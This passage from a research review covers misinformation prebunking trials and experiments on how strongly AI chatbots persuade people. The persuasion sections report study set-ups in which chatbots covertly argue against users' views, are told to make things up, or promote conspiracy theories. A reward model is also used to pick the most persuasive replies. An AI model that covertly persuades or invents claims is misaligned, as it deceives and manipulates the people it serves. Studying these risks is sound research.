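Recognizing a trick matters less if people keep spreading the same material. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) examined what people posted on Twitter, now X. The researchers targeted 967,640 accounts, mostly followers of users whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation, with either the emotional language video or an unrelated one. They expected the inoculated group to post and retweet less content expressing anger or fear and fewer links to unreliable news sites, but found neither effect.

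Most people in the inoculation group had not seen the video, so this result is weak evidence against prebunking. To protect privacy, Twitter used "fuzzy matching", which targeted only about 30% of the accounts on an advertiser's list. Only about a quarter of the targeted users saw a video, so roughly 7.5% of the sample could have benefited. The researchers could not tell which 7.5%, so they had to analyse everyone.

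The pilot campaign shows how much low exposure dilutes an effect. Among tweets with links, 0.475% in the inoculation group and 0.471% in the control group pointed to unreliable sites. If 7.5% of the inoculation group saw the video and each viewer posted 10% fewer such links as a result, the group's rate would fall by only 0.75%, for example from 0.471% to 0.467%. The observed difference between the groups was slightly larger than that, and in the opposite direction. The trial could not have detected even a large effect on viewers, so its null result is almost no evidence that the video fails to change sharing.

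A team could also have used the same data to claim, wrongly, that the video worked, by reporting only the most favourable time window. Roozenbeek and colleagues compared emotional content before and after the campaign started, using windows from one hour to the whole study period. Depending on the window, they found significant effects in different directions, or almost none. They treat these effects as noise and warn that field researchers often choose windows arbitrarily.

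Even a well-designed trial might find little change in sharing. A video can stop someone from sharing a misleading post only if they watched and understood the video, see the post before the lesson fades, and would have shared it by mistake rather than for political reasons. Few people meet all these conditions. Roozenbeek and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which people who took a quiz about spotting troll accounts retweeted less of everything for a week. They may have become more careful, or they may have developed the general suspicion that critics of inoculation worry about.

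### Prebunks written by AI

A prebunk against a specific rumour is useful only if it is written before the rumour spreads, whereas a video about a manipulation technique can run for years. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues had a language model write prebunks from a reusable template and tested them on 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 presidential election. Savat (2026) reports in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* that after people read an article promoting an election rumour, belief in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among those without a prebunk and fell slightly among those who had read the AI's prebunk. The effect was smaller a week later.

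Once experts had refined the AI's instructions, its articles were no less effective without further human review than with it. The skilled work is therefore mostly done once, and each new rumour takes very little extra work. Someone should still check the facts, because a persuasive article can contain mistakes.

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), the same team compared AI-written articles with chatbot conversations. It surveyed 5,432 registered voters in the days before the election and 4,385 of them again the week after. It randomly assigned people to an article or a chatbot, to rumours about either non-citizens voting or errors in the voter rolls, and to a prebunk or a neutral topic such as making a plan to vote. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, worked through a script based on the same articles, asked for reactions and answered questions. Everyone then read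 two published articles that promoted the rumours.

The prebunks lowered agreement with the assigned rumour by 0.32 points on a 0–10 scale, from a starting average of about 4.7. The effect was almost the same for Democrats, independents and Republicans, and 0.20 points of it remained after the election. Agreement with the other set of rumours, which the prebunk had not covered, also fell, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. Oddly, this effect was at least as large as the one on the targeted rumour. Perhaps those rumours were easier to counter because nobody had just read two articles promoting them.

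Before the election, the prebunks raised confidence in an accurate national vote count by 0.16 points, which suggests that they did not simply make people more distrustful. The gain was no longer detectable after the election, which Linegar and colleagues attribute to the "winner effect", in which people trust an election more once their side has won. Republicans' confidence rose by about a full point relative to Democrats', enough to hide the prebunks' much smaller effect.

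The chatbot did not work better than the article, contrary to the team's prediction. In a simple version of the analysis, the article reduced belief in the assigned rumour by 0.66 points and the chatbot by 0.29, a difference just short of statistical significance. The comparison is imprecise because the article groups had only 624 people, while the chatbot groups had 4,808.

Poor engagement may explain some of the chatbot's disadvantage. Most people assigned to it had to leave the survey for another site, and 31% sent fewer than three messages. When the researchers excluded people who had barely engaged with either format, the overall effect rose from 0.32 to 0.46. But the higher figure no longer comes from comparing randomly assigned groups, because people were somewhat less likely to engage with the prebunking chatbot than with the neutral one.

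The experiment therefore gives no reason to prebunk with a chatbot conversation instead of an article, at least when the chatbot follows a script. It also doesn't show that prebunking protects people from AI persuasion, because the chatbot delivered the prebunk and the messages people had to resist were ordinary, non-interactive articles.

### AI presenters

PERIL, a research lab that studies polarization and extremism, tested whether an AI avatar can present a prebunking video as well as a person can. PERIL's *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, published in August 2026, describes two randomized studies of American adults. In the first, 2,394 people saw either no video or a short one about the techniques behind Holocaust distortion, presented by a human creator or by an avatar labelled as AI-generated. The second study, of 3,698 people, applied the method to three other antisemitic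 narratives.

In the first study, 72% of viewers recognized the technique in a new post unrelated to antisemitism, compared with 43% of people who had watched nothing. About four and a half weeks later, the figures were 75% and 63%. The gap narrowed because the control group improved, presumably from taking the test repeatedly. PERIL reports that viewers liked and trusted the avatar noticeably less than the human but learned just as much from it. The brief gives no separate scores for the two presenters, so it's unclear how close the results were. The 20-second AI version taught the technique well at first, but its effect faded faster.

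A recognition quiz can miss harm caused by a prebunking video. In the second study, a video explained the trick of blaming a whole group for what some people do, using as its example the claim that all Jews are responsible for the actions of the Israeli government. Afterwards, 87% of viewers recognized the trick in an unrelated post, compared with 66% of people who had not watched. But the video also made the antisemitic claim seem slightly more credible, and this happened again when PERIL retested the video and tried a slightly different script. A quiz like YouTube's would have recorded only the 21-point gain in recognition. PERIL found the harm only because it also asked people how credible they found the claim.

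### Reach, cost and effect per person

The gains reported for the YouTube and Instagram adverts apply to people who watched a substantial part of them. To estimate the gain per person reached, we can multiply by the share who watched, assuming that everyone else learned nothing:

YouTube: 18% × 4.5 points = 0.8 points

Instagram: 12% × 21.3 points = 2.6 points

If 100,000 people were shown the YouTube advert, about 800 more of them would answer the quiz question correctly the next day. The Instagram figure is higher, but all the doubts about the 21-point result also apply to it.

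The adverts are cheap per view. On YouTube, Roozenbeek and colleagues paid about 5 cents for each person who watched for 30 seconds. Instagram charged van der Linden and colleagues $8.25 for every thousand times the advert appeared, or about 16 cents for each person who watched half of it. If the reported gains are accurate, each additional correct answer cost roughly a dollar on either platform. That is good value only if the answer reflects a skill people will use, rather than a term they have learned.

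AI does little to reduce this cost, because most of the money goes to getting attention rather than to production. One good video about scapegoating can reach millions of people, so making it more cheaply hardly changes the cost per viewer. Cheaper production helps much more with issue-based prebunks, because every rumour needs its own text, sometimes within days. Popular creators offer another way to get attention. PERIL's videos had 78,700 views on TikTok and Instagram, averaging about 34 seconds each, but nobody tested what those viewers learned.

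Warnings could reach people more easily when the persuasion comes from a chatbot. A warning at the top of the chat window would reach every user just before the conversation, without an advertising budget. But the company that runs the chatbot would have to agree to show it, and a company that profits from the persuasion has little reason to.

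## How long the protection lasts

Weeks may pass before someone who watches a video or plays a game meets anything manipulative, so the protection has to last longer than that from a warning at the top of a chat window, which only has to work for the next few minutes. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested a text, a game and a video on 11,759 Americans in five preregistered experiments. They measured the effects immediately, after about 10 days and after about 30 days. Some people also received a booster (a repeated or shortened lesson) at about day 10.

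About half of the text's effect was gone after eight days, but some remained after a month. The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. The video's effect lasted a month in one experiment, although taking a test right after watching probably helped people remember the video.

### The text and the game

The text was an issue-based lesson about climate change. The 1,825 participants in this experiment first estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the right answer is 97%). Some then read a page that explained the scientific consensus and refuted a petition suggesting that scientists disagree, while a control group sorted words. Everyone later saw the petition and estimated again. Each person took only one follow-up test, so earlier tests could not refresh anyone's memory.

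When the petition came straight after the lesson, the control group's average estimate fell from 84.3% to 79.5%, while the inoculated group's rose from 84.7% to 92.1%. The inoculated group was ahead of the control group by 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. People who read the page twice were ahead by 0.48 at day 29, but they didn't differ significantly from people who read it once, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that the second reading helped.

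Much of this effect is probably learning rather than resistance. The two groups' estimates moved apart by about 12 points, but the petition had lowered the control group's estimate by only 4.8, so most of the gap must come from people raising their estimates after reading about the consensus. Remembering a fact for a month is useful, but it is easier than withstanding an argument.

In the second experiment, 674 people rated the reliability of misleading social media posts. Immediately after playing *Bad News*, players rated the posts 0.78 lower than the control group did. Nine days later the difference was 0.24, which was not significant. There was also no significant effect at day 29, even for people who had played a new five-minute booster version, in which players revise three techniques of their choice. But Maertens and colleagues had planned for 220 people per group and ended up with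 135, and their Bayesian analysis was inconclusive, so a small effect may have remained. The ratings also covered only misleading posts, so some of the initial 0.78 difference may reflect suspicion of posts in general.

| Lesson | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
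| Emotional language video, third experiment | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

These results don't prove that texts outlast games. The 95% confidence intervals after the first week overlap widely, at 0.21 to 0.56 for the text and −0.01 to 0.50 for the game. The text's test was also easier, because participants saw the same petition that the text had refuted, whereas *Bad News* players had to apply lessons about six techniques to new posts. Maertens and colleagues cite another study in which a text's effect faded faster than a game's when both taught techniques, so the content of a lesson may matter more than its format.

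### The videos and their boosters

The other three experiments used the video about emotional language from the earlier trials. In the first, with 2,219 people, a 30-second version worked as well as the full video of 1 minute 48 seconds. The second used the short version with 4,821 people and added a test after four days.

The third experiment, with 2,220 people, compared different boosters. Everyone rated manipulative and neutral posts immediately after the first video and again at day 29. At about day 9, people who had seen the inoculation video watched one of four follow-ups:

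- an unrelated video, which served as no booster;
- the inoculation video again;
- a threat booster, with emotional music and a warning about manipulation but no explanation of how it works;
- a memory booster, which repeated the explanation without the warning or the music.

At day 29, people without a booster were still better than the control group at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, by 0.23. The advantage over the control group was almost the same with the threat booster (0.26) and the repeated video (0.25), but it was 0.44 with the memory booster. Going by the published figures, the difference between the memory booster and no booster is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

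All five experiments had high dropout. The text experiment lost 24% of participants by the 10-day test and 48% by the 30-day test, and the game experiment lost 33% and 47%. The first video experiment lost 36%, and the second lost between 24% and 40%, depending on the follow-up. The third video experiment, which required people to return twice, lost 60%. Dropout rates differed between groups by less than 10 percentage points, so comparisons between them are probably fair.

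Comparing day 29 with day 0 is less reliable. Maertens and colleagues calculate that 78% of the video's effect remained without a booster, but the starting figure comes from 5,703 people and the final one from the 2,220 who completed every stage. Those who stayed were 53 years old on average, compared with 46 in the other two video experiments. If they were also more attentive than those who dropped out, the video may have affected them more at first, in which case they lost more of the effect than the calculation suggests.

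### A test can act as a booster

The immediate rating task in the third video experiment let everyone practise. In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) found that such practice can make a very large difference. Two days after watching a video, people who had rated posts right after it outscored the control group by 0.42 at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones. People who took their first test after two days outscored the control group by only 0.01. A second study found much the same with a game.

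Testing also explains why two earlier experiments on *Bad News* had different results. In Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, the game's effect stayed stable for at least three months in an experiment that tested players regularly. In a second experiment without regular testing, the effect was no longer significant after two months. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, gives a duration of at least a week, or three months or more with brief reminders, so the longer figure does not apply to a single lesson.

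So the video's month-long effect probably applies to people who practised what they had learned. Someone who sees a prebunking advert usually gets no practice, so the lesson may fade within days. This is another reason to doubt that the lasting gain van der Linden and colleagues reported from their Instagram advert came mostly from learning. By contrast, the gain from PERIL's videos shrank by more than half in about a month.

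### The loss slows down

Maertens and colleagues compare the decline with an exponential forgetting curve. In a simple exponential decline, the effect loses the same share of its remaining size every day, so it has a constant half-life. The paper gives no half-life, but we can work one out from the first two results for the climate text:

half-life = 8 × ln 2 ÷ ln(0.739 ÷ 0.384) ≈ 8.5 days

If the decline continued at that rate, the effect at day 29 would be:

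0.739 × ½^(29 ÷ 8.5) ≈ 0.07

The observed effect at day 29 was 0.28, four times what a constant half-life would predict. Between day 8 and day 29 the effect shrank with a half-life of about 47 days, so the loss seems to have slowed considerably after the first week. But the estimates are imprecise. If the true effect at day 8 was 0.56, the top of its confidence interval, a constant half-life would predict 0.27 at day 29, which is close to the observed effect without any slowing.

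Memory research gives another reason to expect it. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how quickly he forgot lists of nonsense syllables. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with one of them as the only subject. He spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after gaps of 20 minutes to 31 days, and the results were similar to Ebbinghaus's. Ebbinghaus described his data with a power function and later with a logarithmic one. *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, a survey of research on forgetting, describes these as the two leading candidates for the shape of the forgetting curve. Both fall steeply and then flatten more than a simple exponential does.

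A power function also fits the results for the climate text. The curve *d* = 0.739 × (1 + *t*)^−0.30, where *t* is the number of days since the lesson, passes through the first two results and predicts 0.27 at day 29, close to the observed 0.28. Many other curves would fit three points just as well, so this one is only a rough guide.

A later game about vaccine misinformation, *Bad Vaxx*, showed a similar pattern. Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, tested each person once, on a random day in the month after playing. The effect averaged 0.76 over the first ten days and about 0.3 in each of the next two ten-day periods, when it was no longer statistically significant. The first figure comes from only 46 people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Players had also done exercises with feedback and written a message to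 warn others, both of which should have helped them remember the lesson.

None of these results shows protection growing in the days after the lesson, though some inoculation researchers have expected it to. McGuire's version of that idea may still be right, because he was explaining protection against new arguments, and the climate experiment tested people only against the petition they had read about.

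### Memory and motivation

Maertens and colleagues compared McGuire's explanation, that threat motivates people to resist, with one based on memory, and then combined the two in what they call the memory-motivation model. In this model, a warning motivates people to engage with the lesson, which helps them learn and remember it. Their memory of the lesson is the main thing that protects them later, and motivation matters largely because it strengthens that memory.

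To test the model, the researchers measured memory with factual questions about the lesson, such as which example the video had used to show a headline becoming more emotional. They measured motivation by asking people how much they agreed with statements about wanting to resist misinformation. Memory was consistently the better predictor of how well people did. In the game experiment, motivation predicted how much people remembered but did not directly predict how they rated misleading posts. The memory tests were less reliable than the motivation questions. Measurement error usually makes a predictor look weaker, so memory may matter even more than these results suggest.

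But the link between memory and protection is mainly a correlation. Attentive people probably remember more of a video and also read posts more carefully, even if remembering the video doesn't make them more careful. The booster results are better evidence because the researchers assigned the boosters at random, but they are mixed. Repeating the inoculation video improved memory by 0.33, slightly more than the memory booster did (0.27), yet it hardly improved people's judgement of posts. Second doses of the text and the game also improved memory, by 0.74 and 0.54, without a clear gain in protection. Perhaps remembering how a technique works helps but remembering the video's example headline does not, and a memory score that combines the two would hide the difference.

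The evidence against threat is also weaker than it looks. The threat booster was meant to raise motivation but changed it by only 0.02, so the experiment could not show what would happen if people became more motivated. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, the inoculation researcher John Banas doubted that this booster was ever going to work, because it gave people nothing to think about. Maertens and colleagues accepted the point and added it to their paper.

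One study outside inoculation research did try to give people a stronger reason to care. In *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, Orosz, Faragó and colleagues (2024) asked Hungarian students to read six strategies for spotting misinformation and then explain them in a letter to an older relative. Four weeks later, with no booster, these students scored 0.21 higher than a control group at telling true political headlines from false ones. They believed false headlines less and true ones just as much, so they had not simply become suspicious. But a Bayesian analysis of the overall gain favoured no effect by about four to one, and the researchers had not preregistered their hypotheses about political news. Students also rehearsed the strategies by writing the letter, so either motivation or rehearsal could explain the result.

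### How often people would need reminding

If the protection fades because people forget what they learned, the first reminder should probably come within a week or two, when forgetting is fastest. Later reminders could be further apart. Monthly is a reasonable first guess, because boosted groups in the text and video experiments still did better than the control group about 20 days after the booster. Each reminder should explain the technique again or let people practise it, since a warning alone added little in the video experiment.

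This schedule is partly guesswork, because none of these experiments gave people more than one planned booster. Maertens and colleagues expect repeated reminders to slow forgetting, and in their reply to a reviewer they predicted that more than five boosters would make the effects last for many months. The reviewer had objected to calling 30 days "long-term" and to comparing such short-lived effects with vaccination. Maertens and colleagues answered that memory researchers use "long-term" for anything beyond a few seconds, but they added to the paper that psychological inoculation is generally weaker than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner.

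Getting people to come back may be harder than choosing the interval. Nearly half of the participants in the text and game experiments missed the 30-day test even though they were offered money to take it, and people who aren't paid would presumably be less likely to return.

All of these follow-ups tested people on fixed messages (a petition, headlines or social media posts). *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), which studies a chatbot that corrects misinformation, also notes that the lasting effects in its review all came from static or educational formats. In a conversation, people have to recall the lesson while following the chatbot's replies, so protection could fade sooner than it does with headlines. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that the effect of AI persuasion also fades, so a trial would need to vary the time between lesson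 and conversation separately from the time between conversation and final measurement.

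## How strongly AI conversations persuade and what personalization adds

The benefit of a defence such as prebunking depends partly on how much AI would persuade people without it. In experiments, discussing politics with a recent AI model typically moves people's views about 9 to 13 points on a 0–100 scale, further than skilled human persuaders move them. Most of this effect is gone within ten months, and a chatbot that inserted its arguments into everyday use for eight weeks had hardly any effect. The models persuade mainly by presenting a lot of evidence for one side. Giving them personal data about the user adds less than half a point.

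### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. They compared these people with a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political. This comparison should mostly cancel out the drift from extreme to milder answers that complicates Orchinik and Rand's figures.

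The AI models beat every group of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Number | How far they moved people (points) | The AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

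All the human persuaders except the random workers were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament had 1,154 entrants. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The typical canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations on the job. No individual did better than the AI's average, and the best, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

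In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Participants were giving away money they had just received, so the result is weak evidence about larger gifts. But it makes it less likely that the AI changes only people's answers on rating scales.

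Other experiments find large effects, though the size varies with the subject. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, across 19,145 people, that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Smithsonian magazine reports that in experiments before national elections, chatbots moved voters' ratings of candidates by about ten points in Canada and Poland but by only a little over two in the United States, presumably because Americans had firmer opinions about their presidential candidates.

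### Why limiting speed and length removed the AI's lead

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To narrow this gap, the researchers first gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them the AI's instructions, how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

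The researchers also limited the AI to a debater's message length and speed, about 55 words per message with a 92-second delay. Its lead over the coached debaters, the most persuasive human group, fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 30%, without any warning or training for the people it talked to.

The limits also lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment by only about half as much. This fits the researchers' explanation that the AI is more persuasive than humans because it supplies more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. When the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the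 AI was not significantly more persuasive than humans.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that the number of claims matters. They had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, and compared models that differed in size, training and instructions. For each change, the table gives its effect in points beside the effect of a comparable AI without that change.

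| Change to the AI | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model that picks replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model that picks replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personal data about the user | 0.43 | 8.5 |

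The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in post-training, the adjustments developers make after a model's main training. That difference increased persuasion by more than the 3.19 points predicted from using a hundred times more computing power.

Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This form of post-training made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so someone who wants a persuasive chatbot doesn't need access to the largest commercial models.

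Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. This may only mean that the models were bad at these methods. But the human persuaders in the later experiments also did no better when they relied on stories, shared values or listening than on information.

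Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. This association is across sets of instructions that also differed in other ways, so it doesn't show that adding a claim to the same conversation would have this effect.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of facts more directly, in two experiments on 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, GPT-4 argued against the theory each person had named, and average belief fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 0–100 scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they told it to inform people without trying to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points.

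The same experiment seems to contradict the idea that quantity matters. A concise version of the chatbot used about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, no less than with the full version. But we can estimate how much such a cut should cost. In the British experiments, going from about 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points. If all of that came from the missing claims, and if equal proportional cuts cost the same, then:

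expected loss = 4.2 × ln(26.2 ÷ 17.7) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.5 points

The conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, so it would have missed a loss of this size. Costello and colleagues suggest that people need the right piece of counterevidence more than a large amount of it. Both explanations could be true, because an AI that makes more claims is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person.

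### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations, after comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

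Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion, since a model that has to produce many supporting facts will run out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

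False claims seem to work about as well as true ones. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, accurate and inaccurate claims were similarly associated with persuasion and with people's sense that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's impression that their partner had lied or made things up. Consistent with this, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models instructed to promote conspiracy theories can increase belief in them.

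A user who spotted every false claim would still face the true ones, which make up about 70% of all claims even in the most persuasive and least accurate set-up.

### Stored data and adaptation within the dialogue

An AI can tailor its arguments to a person in two ways. It can use data stored before the conversation, such as age, party, personality or earlier survey answers. It can also adapt to what the person types, which requires no prior data. Fears about political microtargeting are mostly about stored data.

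Two experiments from 2025 seem to disagree about how much such data helps. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found an advantage for a GPT-4 debater that had personal data about its opponent. By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found little benefit from either tailoring or interaction. They assigned 1,862 Americans in a study on immigration and 1,819 in a study on teachers' political views in the classroom to control groups or to one of four kinds of persuasion by GPT-4:

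- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the person's survey answers;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model encouraged people to find their own reasons for changing their minds.

All four moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, without clear differences between them, although Argyle and colleagues had expected the effects to increase in that order.

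Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study comes close to settling how much personalization adds. They tested giving the model each person's initial rating and written reasons, training it on personalized conversations, and using a reward model that also used nine demographic and political details. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues could detect only differences of about two points or more, so they would have missed a gain this small. Salvi and colleagues mainly compared AI with human debaters, and an AI can be more persuasive than a human even if personal data contributes little.

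Hackenburg and colleagues take their result to mean that people differ only a little in which arguments persuade them. A second, simpler reason may be that a model that starts with no information about someone can infer their views from their first few messages, so stored data adds little.

Dialogue adds more to persuasion than stored data does. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with a single 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4o, the message moved people by 6.1 points and a conversation added 2.9. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. The message alone therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. This helps explain why Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for dialogue, since their effects were so small that the same proportional gain would have been only one or two points.

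The second experiment in *Just the Facts* suggests an even smaller role for dialogue. Each participant first wrote down their conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it. Some then talked with GPT-5.2, while others received a single message from it answering what they had written. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, by 11.8 after the single message and by 1.4 in a control group that talked to the AI about something unrelated. After adjusting for initial belief, the researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect. The uncertainty runs from 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may have added a lot or nothing.

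In both comparisons, the AI also had room to make more claims over six or seven turns of conversation than in a single message, so some of the advantage of dialogue may come from the number of claims and not from answering objections. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare a conversation with a fixed text of the same length. If the first long reply produces most of the effect, a defence that starts midway through the conversation may come too late.

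People may also be less inclined to argue with an AI than with another person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies saw an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing with it pointless.

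If this holds for politics, telling people that they are talking to an AI could weaken their resistance. It may not, since few people care much about when others exercise. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which people changed their minds by similar amounts whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, the researchers who had compared AI with expert humans asked 2,782 of their participants to rate the same policy positions again, five to ten months after their conversations (about ten in most cases). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about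 four and a half months later. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the AI's remaining effect could be close to zero.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The effect probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly, much like the protection from the climate text in Maertens and colleagues' experiment. If people kept losing 60% of the remaining effect each month, almost none would be left after ten months, but about 14% was. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and conversations, so the comparison is rough. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer. Costello and colleagues note that the fall in belief in their original experiments had hardly changed after two months.

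This fading also limits the lasting benefit of a defence. If a warning halved the AI's effect and the rest faded at the usual rate, the warning would prevent more than 6 points of attitude change on the day, but only about 1 point ten months later. The benefit is therefore greatest when people act soon after the conversation, for example by buying something or by voting the next morning. Repeated conversations could keep the effect alive, but these experiments did not test that.

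### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Experiments pay people to sit through a political argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that outside experiments, a persuader has to get people to receive the message before they can accept it. A general-purpose chatbot could avoid this problem by working its arguments into conversations that people start for other reasons.

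Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. (The 21 points refer to a share of people, so they are not comparable with the 13-point shift on a 0–100 scale.)

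The covert effect depends on both how often the topic came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. Someone who never mentions economic policy to a chatbot won't see its arguments about it, just as most of the people targeted on Twitter never saw the inoculation video. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade. The experiment is therefore good evidence that covert persuasion on one policy has little effect in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that people resist such arguments when they see them.

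Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reaches a similar view because the technology is widely available but has had no visible effects in the real world. This evidence is weaker, since a shift of a point or two in public opinion would be hard to trace to chatbots.

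The conclusion applies best to general assistants whose users choose the subject. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters, and in those exchanges the campaign chooses the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot which party to vote for or which laptop to buy has also raised the subject without any pressure.

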